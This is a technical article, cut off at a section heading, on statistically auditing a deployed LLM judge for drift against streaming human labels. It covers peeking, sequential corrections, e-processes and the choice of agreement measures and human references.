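# Anytime-valid sequential auditing of a deployed model judge against streaming human labels

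## What a model judge is and what an audit of it has to decide

A model judge is an AI model whose verdicts stand in for those of a human reviewer. Given an item, such as a social media post or a chatbot's answer, and a written standard, it predicts the verdict a reviewer applying that standard would give, such as allow or remove, or pass or fail. Most current judges are large language models (LLMs), and researchers call using them this way "LLM-as-a-judge". Anytime-valid sequential auditing is a statistical method for monitoring a deployed judge. People label a small share of the items the judge has already decided, and after each new label an auditor can check whether the judge and people still agree often enough. "Anytime-valid" means that the stated risk of a wrong conclusion holds however often the auditor checks and whenever the auditor stops.

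Organisations use model judges because human attention is scarce. *CoPE* (2025) explains that frontline reviewers and machine learning models make the vast majority of moderation decisions on large platforms, and that developers train the models to predict what the reviewers would decide. These predictions are far cheaper than human review. Pinterest, for example, used to estimate the amount of policy-violating content from the majority vote of three human labels per item. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* that switching to an LLM cut the cost more than thirtyfold and the turnaround time tenfold. Each item sent back to a person reduces that saving, so an audit has to work with few human labels.

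Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe first-hand how Netflix checks a model judge against human reviewers. One model writes hundreds of thousands of short explanations a week of why a member might like a title, and three judges check each explanation, each against a different criterion. A rejected explanation goes back to the writing model with the judge's reason, and the system drops it after three failed retries. Each week the team also draws about 300 explanations for human review. At least three raters label each one, and the team scores the judge and each rater against the majority label. An alert goes out if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. No alert came during a five-week test on tens of millions of members, so the re-tuning that an alert should trigger has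 never run online. The evidence comes from months of experiments rather than continuous operation.

### Why a test at launch is not enough

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common practice in which a team compares the model with human experts once and, if agreement reaches a chosen threshold, relies on the model alone from then on. This test measures agreement on one period's traffic, with one version of the model and one version of the rules.

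A judge that stays the same can still lose agreement with human labels when its traffic changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this "judge drift". To produce it, they gave judges streams of 500 turns from e-commerce conversations, which people had scored from 1 to 5, and abruptly changed the mix of scores after turn 214. The judge's instructions stayed fixed for 50 turns on either side of the change, so the two stretches differ only in their traffic. With one method of writing the instructions, the median error of a judge built on GPT-5.4-nano rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points. The error of a judge built on Gemma 4 rose from 0.34 to 1.04, while that of another Gemma judge, whose instructions contained selected examples, changed little (0.56 to 0.53). The streams were short and the shift was artificial, so the experiment shows that an unchanged judge can drift but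 not how often this happens in practice.

Hostile users can cause a more severe shift. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on text distorted by adversarial attacks and found that the judges performed close to chance.

Drift, in the wider sense of any change over time in the agreement rate, can also come from the judge itself. Another company often runs the judge, and *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a new version or an unannounced prompt change can alter its scoring. The rules may also change. When Pinterest revises a policy, experts relabel the same benchmark items under the new wording because some of the correct answers have changed.

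Kong and colleagues write, "A judge well-aligned at deployment will not stay aligned." Their own judge stayed within its band for five weeks, so the claim is better read as a reason to keep checking than as a finding.

### Guarantees calibrated once

Some launch tests come with a mathematical guarantee. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the pattern for judges that choose the better of two texts. Their judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold; otherwise the item goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough the system abstains. The threshold comes from a calibration set, usually of 500 items with human labels. The procedure starts from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the disagreements between judge and human among the items that reach it. From that count it computes an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.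 It then loosens the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before the bound exceeds a tolerated risk α. The resulting theorem states that

P(judge agrees with human | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the calibration set happened to flatter the judge. On chatbot comparisons with a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.1, the method met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and it gave a verdict on 63.2% of the items.

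The theorem assumes that the calibration items and all later items are independent draws from one distribution. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and the success rate stayed above 90%. This was a mild change, because the source of the conversations and the judges were the same in both halves. Neither is guaranteed to stay the same for long once a judge is deployed.

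Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found problems even when the traffic did not change. The search for a threshold works well only if higher confidence goes with less disagreement, and in their data this was not always true. They trained a small network to produce better-ordered confidence scores. With the same 85% target and δ = 0.1, one chain of judges then met the target in 94.8% of runs on AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following tasks, but in only 51.6% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With the older confidence score, the HH-RLHF figure was 46.9%. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since success in each run is determined by the agreement measured on a finite test sample.

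Their analysis also assumes a distribution that "remains fixed but unknown". Newer methods have extended the approach. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, handle a choice among up to twenty candidates, and Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let an unsure judge search the web before it abstains. Both still need future items to resemble the calibration items statistically. None of these procedures uses labels that arrive after calibration, so none can detect when this condition fails.

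### The running example

A hypothetical moderation judge gives 10,000 verdicts a day, each "allow" or "remove". Before launch, it agreed with human reviewers on 450 of 500 items. A binomial bound like the one in *Trust or Escalate* puts its disagreement rate at no more than about 12.5%, with 95% confidence. If the traffic shifts three months later and the true rate climbs to 20%, the bound from launch will still be 12.5%. The auditor therefore draws 40 of each day's verdicts at random and has people label those items immediately.

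In this random sample, every verdict has the same 0.4% chance of selection (40 in 10,000), whatever the post contains and whether or not anyone complained. The 40 items therefore represent the day's traffic, apart from chance differences. A sample of 40 appeals would overrepresent verdicts that users think are wrong, because those are the ones they appeal.

The auditor codes each label as 1 if the judge and the human gave the same verdict and 0 if they did not. For example, a post that the judge removed and the human would allow counts as 0. The average of these numbers is the share of agreement in the sample. The auditor wants to know the agreement rate, written *p*, which is the probability of a 1 for an item drawn from current traffic. The decision depends on two values of *p* fixed in advance: a healthy level of 90%, at which the auditor should leave the judge alone, and a failing level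 of 80%, at which nobody should rely on it. Over a full day, the judge gives 1,000 verdicts that a human would not have given at the healthy level and 2,000 at the failing level. In the daily sample, the expected number of agreements is 36 at the healthy level and 32 at the failing level, a difference of four labels.

Chance easily blurs a gap of that size. Suppose 34 of the 40 labels agree, or 85%. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a share *p̂* among *n* labels is

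*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

which here runs from about 74% to 96%. The "95%" describes the procedure: if the auditor drew many samples of 40 and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true *p*. This one contains both the healthy and the failing level, so it settles nothing. A week at the same share gives 238 agreements in 280 labels and an interval from about 81% to 89%. Now both levels lie outside. The judge appears to be better than failing and worse than healthy, and an auditor could correctly report both.

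### Two decisions and two mistakes

An auditor issues a clearance when the labels show agreement above the failing level, and an alarm when they show agreement below the healthy level. Each decision rejects a null hypothesis, an assumption that the auditor keeps until the data make it hard to believe. For an alarm, the null hypothesis is that *p* is at least 90%, and for a clearance, it is that *p* is at most 80%. The auditor can mistakenly reject a true null hypothesis by raising an alarm on a judge at or above the healthy level (a false alarm) or by clearing a judge at or below the failing level (a false clearance). A test's error probability is the probability that it rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true.

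A simple rule for a single day shows how the two error probabilities behave. The auditor clears the judge if at least 37 of the 40 labels agree, raises an alarm if at most 32 agree, and otherwise decides nothing. The binomial distribution gives these chances:

| Agreements out of 40 | Decision | Chance if *p* = 90% | Chance if *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 to 40 | Clearance | 42.3% | 2.8% |
| 33 to 36 | None | 53.5% | 40.9% |
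| 0 to 32 | Alarm | 4.2% | 56.3% |

The risk of a false alarm is 4.2% and the risk of a false clearance is 2.8%. Both are reasonably small, but on more than half of all days the audit neither clears a healthy judge nor raises an alarm.

The two mistakes have different consequences. After a false clearance, the failing judge stays in service and gives 1,000 more disputed verdicts a day than a healthy one would, or 30,000 in a month. The harm depends on what the judge is used for. At Netflix, a bad explanation that passes reaches members, while a good one that fails is only rewritten or dropped, so the team gives more weight to catching bad ones. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), Pinterest uses its judge's labels only for statistics and not to act against posts or users.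 A false clearance there would distort a published trend. In the running example, a false clearance would lead to legitimate posts being taken down and harmful ones staying up.

A false alarm wastes effort on a judge that works. If people took over all 10,000 daily verdicts while engineers investigated, they would need 250 times the audit's usual number of labels. Needless re-tuning can also make the judge worse. In the experiment by Kleinkop and colleagues, some repeatedly re-tuned judges did worse just after the shift than the original judge, which was never re-tuned. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will also be slower to act on a real one.

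To clear a judge, an auditor has to reject the hypothesis that it is failing, using a separate test with its own error probability. The absence of an alarm is not enough. In the table, a judge at exactly the failing level raises no alarm on 43.7% of days (40.9% with no decision plus 2.8% with a clearance), so an auditor who treated every such day as a clearance would wrongly clear it almost half the time. The alarm test limits only the risk of false alarms, and a test that never raised an alarm would meet that limit. The five weeks without an alert at Netflix call for the same caution, especially because the alert threshold drops when raters disagree among themselves. How reassuring those weeks are depends on how often the rule would have caught a judge whose performance had declined.

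One day's labels are often too few to support a decision, so the auditor can keep them and add the next day's. The auditor then needs a stopping rule, which determines when to stop and act based on the labels seen so far. One such rule is to wait for 280 labels and then decide, but this would leave a judge that collapsed on Monday in service until Sunday. Checking after every label and acting as soon as the evidence suffices is much quicker, but repeated looks raise the risk of error. The interval and percentages above do not account for this, because they hold only for a single look at a sample size fixed beforehand.

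## Why repeated checks of an ordinary confidence interval mislead

An auditor who recomputes a 95% confidence interval as labels arrive, and acts the first time it clears a chosen level, has a higher risk of error than the nominal 5%. Each check is another chance for random variation to move the interval past that level, and an auditor who stops at the first crossing acts on it even when later labels might have reversed it. Statisticians call this "peeking".

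Suppose that the moderation judge agrees with humans on exactly 80% of items, the failing level, and that the team clears it the first time the whole interval lies above 80%. A single check should wrongly clear the judge 2.5% of the time, because half of the nominal 5% error comes from intervals that lie entirely above the true value. With the textbook formula and 40 labels, however, 36 agreements are enough to clear the judge, and a judge at the failing level reaches 36 with a probability of 7.6%. The Wilson interval, which uses the spread that labels would have at the failing level itself, requires 37 agreements and reduces the probability to 2.8%. The calculations below use the Wilson interval to separate the effect of repeated checks from the inaccuracy of the textbook formula.

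On the second day the team pools its 80 labels and needs 72 agreements to clear the judge. The chance of a false clearance on at least one of the two days is 3.6%, a modest increase because the two checks share 40 labels. About 80% of the first day's false clearances would have failed the second check, but in those cases the team has already stopped and never runs it. For example, a judge cleared with 37 agreements needs at least 35 among the next 40 labels to reach 72, and at the failing level this happens only 16% of the time.

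### How large the error becomes

In *Statistics* (1974), a two-page note for doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, McPherson reported that ten tests of accumulating data at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%. A stricter threshold of 1.07% at each test brings it back to 5%. The note drew on calculations that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published in 1969. Ludbrook reprints some of them in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003), and Pocock gives a longer list for continuous measurements in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978). The table combines the figures from Ludbrook and Pocock. Each entry is the chance of at least one "significant" result when there is no real effect.

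| Number of tests at the 5% level | Continuous measurements | Yes-or-no outcomes, tested one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | |
| 5 | 14% | |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | |
| Unlimited | 100% | |

For yes-or-no outcomes, the false-alarm rate rises more slowly at first because the earliest tests cannot produce a false alarm. If both outcomes are equally likely, even five identical results in a row are not significant at the 5% level, so only the last five of the first ten tests can produce one. An auditor who checks once a day, after 40 new labels, can get a false alarm at the first check, so their rate is closer to the one in the middle column.

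These tests are two-sided, and by symmetry about half of the error falls on each side. If a judge is exactly at the failing level, ten daily checks therefore have a roughly 10% chance of falsely clearing it, about four times the nominal 2.5%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms if a judge is exactly at the healthy level and the team raises an alarm the first time the interval lies wholly below 90%.

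Some explanations of peeking, including the documentation of one current monitoring tool, GLIDE's *Monitors*, use a different formula for the chance of a false alarm after *t* tests: 1 − (1 − α)^*t*, where α is the false-alarm rate of each test. Ten tests at 5% give 40%, twice McPherson's figure. The formula is correct for tests on separate batches that share no labels. It overstates the error when every test reuses all the earlier labels, because the results then tend to be positively correlated.

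The one-day rule from the previous section wrongly clears a judge at the failing level on 2.8% of days. A team that applied it to fresh labels every day and acted on the first success would have a 25% chance of clearing such a judge within ten days and a 58% chance within thirty. Pooling labels across days is better than starting again each day, but it does not solve the problem.

### Why unlimited checking makes the error certain

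The 100% in the last row follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running total strays from its expected value. Let *A* be the number of agreements among *n* labels and *p* the true agreement rate. The standardised deviation is

*Z* = (*A* − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

For a judge at exactly 80%, *Z* exceeds 1.96 about 2.5% of the time at any one *n* fixed in advance, which produces a false clearance. The theorem covers the whole path of *Z* as labels accumulate, and implies that *Z* keeps returning to values close to √(2 ln ln *n*) with probability one. That quantity grows without limit while the auditor's line stays at 1.96, so *Z* must eventually cross the line.

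A false positive can take a very long time to appear because the quantity √(2 ln ln *n*) grows so slowly. It passes 1.96 only at around 920 labels and reaches 2.29 after a million. This is why a thousand tests produce a false positive only about half the time, although an endless series always does. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the same limit of 100% for clinical trials and cites a simulation in which a treatment with no effect eventually appeared significant.

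When a judge's true agreement rate is below the failing level, repeated checks still inflate the chance of a false clearance but no longer make it certain. To be cleared, a judge with a true rate of 78% must make up a shortfall of two agreements per hundred labels in addition to crossing the usual margin. The shortfall grows in proportion to *n*, whereas chance fluctuations grow only slightly faster than √*n*. On the first day, the judge still has a 1.4% chance of reaching the 37 agreements it needs. After 1,000 labels it would need a result 3.4 standard deviations above its average, and after 10,000 labels, 6.7. Nearly all the risk of a false clearance is therefore in the first weeks, and a judge that hasn't been cleared by then probably never will be.

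The auditor does not know how far the judge is from the threshold, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case, a judge exactly at the threshold. This case is realistic for alarms. A judge exactly at the healthy level is working as it should, but repeated checks of an ordinary confidence interval are certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

### What happens when models are monitored this way

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the problem with yes-or-no data like an auditor's. They generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 outcomes, each with a 60% chance of a "yes", and computed a textbook lower bound with a nominal error rate of 10% as the data came in. A sequence counted as an error from the moment its bound first rose above 60%. In an audit, this would mean wrongly clearing a judge that performs at a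 failing level of 60%. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, the error rate stayed at the nominal level. When they checked it continuously, the error rate quickly exceeded 10%. A bound derived from an e-process, a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever one stops, kept the error rate below 10% in both settings.

*CELEUS* (2026) reports a related failure in Cer-Eval, an earlier method for evaluating language models that keeps adding test items and updating a 95% interval until the interval is narrow enough. On simulated data, the final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, while intervals based on e-processes missed it 2.1% to 3.0% of the time. The 16.1% cannot be attributed to repeated checking alone, because Cer-Eval also uses the same labels to sort items into groups and to compute the interval. *CELEUS* attributes the excess error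 to this double use.

The most direct evidence on model judges comes from *Who Drifted*, in which Li compares three detectors on identical streams. Each stream had 1,200 items. After every fifth item, the current judge rescored an item from a fixed human-labeled set, and the detectors monitored the gap between the judge's score and the human label. Some streams had no change, while the others had one of three changes starting at item 300: a switch to a newer and more lenient model, a stricter scoring prompt, or an artificial drop of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li ran 60 streams for each condition on two datasets, HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) and TL;DR (summaries).

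The z-test, which represents what Li calls the industry default, compares the recent average gap with the original one at the 5% level and repeats the comparison after each new score. Page–Hinkley is a classical detector that adds up deviations from a baseline and raises an alarm when the total moves far enough. Li set its threshold on 60 additional unchanged streams so that it would raise false alarms on 10% of them. The e-process also had an error budget of 10%. The table lists detection rates and delays for the lenient, strict and artificial changes, in that order.

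| Dataset and detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | Changes detected | Median delay in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: repeated z-test | 75% | 73%, 73%, 73% | 130, 138, 40 |
| HelpSteer2: Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8%, 65%, 100% | 555, 530, 295 |
| HelpSteer2: e-process | 3% | 97%, 97%, 97% | 498, 370, 120 |
| TL;DR: repeated z-test | 67% | 83%, 83%, 83% | 168, 72, 50 |
| TL;DR: Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40%, 100%, 100% | 550, 248, 165 |
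| TL;DR: e-process | 3% | 83%, 100%, 100% | 555, 205, 140 |

The z-test's apparent speed is misleading, because its alarms are almost no evidence that the judge has changed. On HelpSteer2 it fired in all 60 streams that contained a change, but in 16 of them it fired before the change. It also fired in three quarters of the streams without a change. This false alarm rate is higher than the first table would suggest for 240 tests, probably because a rolling window discards old scores, which makes successive tests less alike and creates more separate opportunities for a false alarm.

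The comparison between the other two detectors is less clear. With 60 streams, the difference between 8% and 3% is three false alarms, and both detectors stayed within their budgets. The e-process found the lenient change far more often, in 97% of HelpSteer2 streams compared with 8% for the other detector. It was also faster in every case except the lenient change on TL;DR, where the delays were nearly equal. Reliable detection still took 498 items, or about 100 rescored items, compared with 26 for the z-test. Part of the z-test's speed comes from a threshold so loose that it would soon have raised an alarm even without a change.

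### Corrections for planned checks

Medical statisticians faced the same difficulty decades earlier. Pocock surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule. Waiting until the end would have kept patients on the inferior treatment, so statisticians developed methods that allow early checks but make each one stricter.

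The simplest fix for repeated checks is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of checks. With ten checks and a total of 5%, each check uses a threshold of 0.5%. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the total error probability cannot exceed 5%, however the checks are related. The correction is stricter than necessary because successive checks share most of their labels and tend to be wrong together, so the sum counts many errors more than once.

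A group-sequential design takes this overlap into account. The investigator fixes the maximum number of checks and their spacing, and calculates thresholds that bring the total error to exactly 5%. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every check. This threshold is 2.94% for two checks, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten, the last of which is almost the same as McPherson's value. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the O'Brien–Fleming design as very strict at first and less strict as data accumulate. With five checks, it requires a standardised deviation of 4.56 at the first and 2.04 at the last, which is close to the usual 1.96.

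The correction can change a conclusion. Pocock applied the five-check threshold of 1.58% to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and in 23 of 67 on the other. This difference was significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, and Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive".

In the moderation example, a team could plan ten daily checks and stop after at most 400 labels. For several rules based on the 95% interval, the next table gives the number of agreements needed for a clearance and the chance that a healthy judge passes the check on the fifth day.

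| Rule | Needed on day 1 (40 labels) | Needed on day 5 (200 labels) | Chance that a 90% judge passes on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37 | 172 | 97% |
| Pocock, ten checks | 39 | 175 | 90% |
| Bonferroni, ten checks | 40 | 176 | 86% |
| Bonferroni, 400 checks | Impossible | 182 | 37% |

With ten planned checks, the corrections add little width to the interval after the first few days, and even Bonferroni is a reasonable choice. Bonferroni makes the interval much wider if the team checks after every label. Such frequent checks may also bring little benefit. In Pocock's calculations, which assume a 90% chance of detecting a given difference, a trial with five checks needs about 20% more patients than a single-check trial if it runs to the end. When the difference is real, though, the trial often stops early and needs 31% fewer patients on average. With twenty checks, the reduction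 is only slightly larger, at 33%, and testing after every pair of patients was no better than testing five times. This is a strong case for a group-sequential design in an audit with a fixed end, such as a two-week trial of a new judge.

These designs depend on a plan, which is difficult to make for a deployed judge because it has no natural last day. According to Ludbrook, the classical methods all require investigators to plan their interim analyses in advance, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, still recommends setting out the adjustments in the trial protocol. If the team reaches its tenth check without a decision and carries on with the same threshold, the total error rises above 5%. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that any fixed threshold will eventually be crossed, whether it is 1.06% or 5%.

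Under alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, the investigator decides in advance how much of the permitted error α may be used by the time each fraction of the data has arrived, but does not have to fix the dates of the checks. A team with a limit of 400 labels might spread its 2.5% risk of false clearance evenly over them. A first check at 40 labels could then use 0.25%. If the next check came at 200 labels, it could use another 1%, and the team would set the threshold so that the chance of first crossing it at that check was 1%.

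Two restrictions remain. The team must know the maximum number of labels in advance, because the fractions refer to it, and no budget is left once the team reaches that number. The timing of the checks also must not depend on the results. An auditor who sees the agreement rate climb towards the line and adds a check the next morning has chosen a moment when luck was already favourable, and the calculated thresholds do not allow for this. In practice, people check a judge more often when something in its record has caught their attention.

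Bonferroni can cover an endless series of checks if the shares of the error budget shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two such schemes on their simulated data. One halves the share at every check, giving α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on. The other makes the share at check *i* proportional to 1/*i*². Both are valid at every scheduled check, but their intervals are wide. With halving, the threshold becomes stricter as fast as the data accumulate, so the interval stops shrinking. In the moderation example, with one check a day, its lower end would always be at least about 7.5 percentage points below the observed agreement rate, even after years of labels. With the 1/*i*² scheme, the intervals do keep shrinking. When Podkopaev and Ramdas applied it after every batch of 25 observations, its lower bound was still looser than the e-process's at every sample size they considered,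 and the gap was substantial when they applied it after every observation.

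## Fixing the measure, the levels and the error budgets before the first label

An anytime-valid guarantee covers only a test that the auditor has fully specified beforehand. An auditor who switches to another measure of agreement after a week of poor results, or lowers the failing level from 80% to 78%, has chosen the test to fit the data, and no correction for repeated checks accounts for that. Before the first label arrives, the auditor must decide how to measure agreement, whose verdict to compare with the judge's, which levels to test and how to divide the permitted error among the tests.

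### Choosing the measure

Raw agreement, the share of matching verdicts, is the simplest measure, but it can mislead badly when one verdict is rare. Suppose human reviewers would allow 95% of the posts in the running example. A judge that always answers "allow" then agrees with them 95% of the time, which is above the healthy level of 90%, yet it lets through all 500 harmful posts a day.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme case from Meta, in which two judges assessed 1,000 items, 83 of which broke the rules.

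| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless items wrongly flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B scores higher on raw agreement because it makes fewer mistakes on the common harmless items. Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, which averages the agreement rates within the two human verdict classes, so one missed violation here counts as much as 11 wrongly flagged items. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges, but a moderation team may not accept that weighting. Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but wrongly flags 64 more items, or four for each extra violation caught.

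A severity-weighted loss makes explicit how much a wrongful removal counts relative to a missed violation. The auditor might score each agreement as 0, each missed violation as 1 and each wrongful removal as 0.2. The average loss is then 0.047 for judge A, 0.050 for judge B and 0.083 for a judge that allows everything. Judge B would have a lower average loss than judge A if a wrongful removal scored more than 0.25. The framework of Podkopaev and Ramdas works with any loss that has a fixed upper limit, so an auditor can monitor this average as they would raw agreement. The healthy and failing levels then have to be average losses too, and someone has to justify the weights.

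The auditor can also keep the two classes apart. Sensitivity is the share of posts humans would remove that the judge removes too, and specificity is the share of posts humans would allow that the judge also allows. If π is the share of posts that humans would remove, raw agreement is

*p* = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

When π is 5%, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 50% lowers *p* by only two points. *p* can also fall while both class rates stay the same. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 92% specificity has a raw agreement of 90.4% when 5% of posts are harmful and 85.6% when 20% are. The class rates also show how well the judge's own counts track a trend. Collot and colleagues point out that when the true share of violations changes, the share the judge flags changes by that amount multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*. For this judge *J* is 0.52,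 so a true rise of ten points would look like a rise of about five.

The proportions of the two kinds of error vary. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, tested seven language models on Bluesky posts. On posts on which all the human moderators agreed, the models' sensitivity to rudeness was 95% to 98% and their specificity was 91% to 96%. For intolerance and threats, specificity was 98% to 100%, but most models' sensitivity was substantially lower.

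The drawback of class rates is that each one uses only some of the labels. In the running example, only about two of the 40 daily labels are for posts that humans would remove, so sensitivity takes 20 times as long to measure as raw agreement. The auditor in this example keeps raw agreement as the main measure and adds a separate test for each class.

### Cohen's kappa and how to bound it

Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall share of verdicts:

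κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The judge that always says "allow" has *P*ₒ = *P*ₑ = 95%, so its kappa is 0 despite its high raw agreement.

A different problem with kappa is that it falls when one verdict dominates, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half the posts are harmful and 0.43 if 5% are. In an evaluation of legal summaries, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern when a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash looked for misconduct by coding agents. Its kappa was 0.85 for improper file reading but −0.01 for tampering with the environment, where violations were rare. *Are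 LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewrites kappa as 1 − (disagreement rate)/(1 − *P*ₑ). Kappa therefore adds no information to the disagreement rate while the shares of verdicts stay fixed, and it moves when those shares change.

An auditor who still wants to monitor kappa cannot treat it as an average, because no single item has a kappa. The solution is to bound the probabilities from which it is computed. Each label falls into one of four cells: both allow, both remove, only the judge removes, or only the human removes. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, construct a region that contains all the cell probabilities at once. For each candidate set of probabilities θ, and with *S*ᵢ labels so far in cell *i*, they compute

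*O*ₙ(θ) = (average of ∏ φᵢ^*S*ᵢ over all possible sets φ) / ∏ θᵢ^*S*ᵢ.

The denominator is the likelihood of the observed sequence of labels under θ, and the numerator is its average likelihood over all alternatives. A large ratio is evidence against θ. The region after *n* labels contains every θ whose ratio is below 1/*u*. If the true cell probabilities stay constant, then with probability at least 1 − *u* they remain inside the region after every label. The lowest kappa in the region is then a lower bound that holds at every check. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) applies similar reasoning to relative risks and odds ratios, which, like kappa, are not averages.

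Suppose that ten days of auditing produce these 400 labels:

| | Human allows | Human removes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge allows | 356 | 4 |
| Judge removes | 24 | 16 |

Raw agreement is 93% and kappa is 0.50. With *u* = 5%, a numerical search of the region finds a lowest kappa of about 0.12. In that worst case, the judge catches only a third of the harmful posts. The bound is loose because only 20 labels are for posts that humans would remove. Even after 4,000 labels in the same proportions, or 100 days of auditing, it would reach only about 0.35. Kappa is therefore limited by the same shortage of labels as sensitivity, and it is harder to interpret, so it works better as a supplementary figure than as the basis for an alarm.

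### Choosing the human reference

An agreement rate also depends on which human verdict the auditor compares with the judge's. Using a single reviewer costs least, but people often disagree about the same post. Chou and colleagues took 520 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled rude and 786 random posts with no label, and two of the researchers judged them again by the service's definition. Agreement between any two of the three human sources, the service and the two researchers, ranged from 83% to 92%. The language models agreed with the service on 84% to 91% of the posts. If the healthy level had been set at 90% for these posts, some of the humans would therefore have triggered alarms. People would probably agree more often on ordinary traffic, where rude posts are much rarer.

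Disagreement among human reviewers limits how often any judge can match them. If a share *q* of reviewers would remove a given post, the best possible verdict matches a randomly chosen reviewer with probability max(*q*, 1 − *q*). Two random reviewers match each other with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Suppose reviewers are unanimous on 80% of posts and split 70 to 30 on the rest. Two random reviewers then agree on 91.6% of posts, and no judge can agree with a random reviewer on more than 94%. If the judge is instead compared with the majority vote of three reviewers, the limit rises to 95.7%.

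The choice of reviewer can affect measured agreement as much as the quality of the judge does. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with another on 80.4% to 90.2%. The annotators labelled different claims, so the gap is not purely a difference in strictness, but it is almost as large as the gap between a healthy and a failing judge in the running example. If a single reviewer labelled all the posts, replacing that reviewer could look like drift in the judge. Assigning posts at random to reviewers from a stable pool reduces this risk.

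A majority verdict removes some individual variation. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compared an image judge with four annotators. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each annotator and 0.73 against their majority, higher than for any pair of humans. A failing level chosen for one reference therefore does not carry over to another. Alternatively, two reviewers can label each post, with an expert settling disagreements. If the reviewers agree 88% of the time, this averages 2.12 labels per post, but some verdicts arrive later.

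Labeling a post more than once leaves fewer labels for other posts. With 40 labels a day, the auditor can check 40 posts once or 13 posts three times. At 90% agreement, the standard error of the day's agreement rate is 4.7 points in the first case and 8.3 in the second. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined a related choice using data on emotions in conversations, where the aim was to predict the votes of a whole panel. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. That supports one label per post for monitoring, although an auditor has a different aim.

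The ceiling can also move over time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between models and humans fell sharply on texts that divided the human coders. An unchanged judge would therefore have a lower agreement rate if the stream contained more borderline posts. Such posts can be common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators gave the same label on only about a quarter of the items. In the running example, the auditor uses one reviewer per post but sends a small random share to a second reviewer to track human agreement. The auditor can then compare the judge's agreement rate with the human rate. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% rate at which the annotators agreed with each other.

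### Setting the levels

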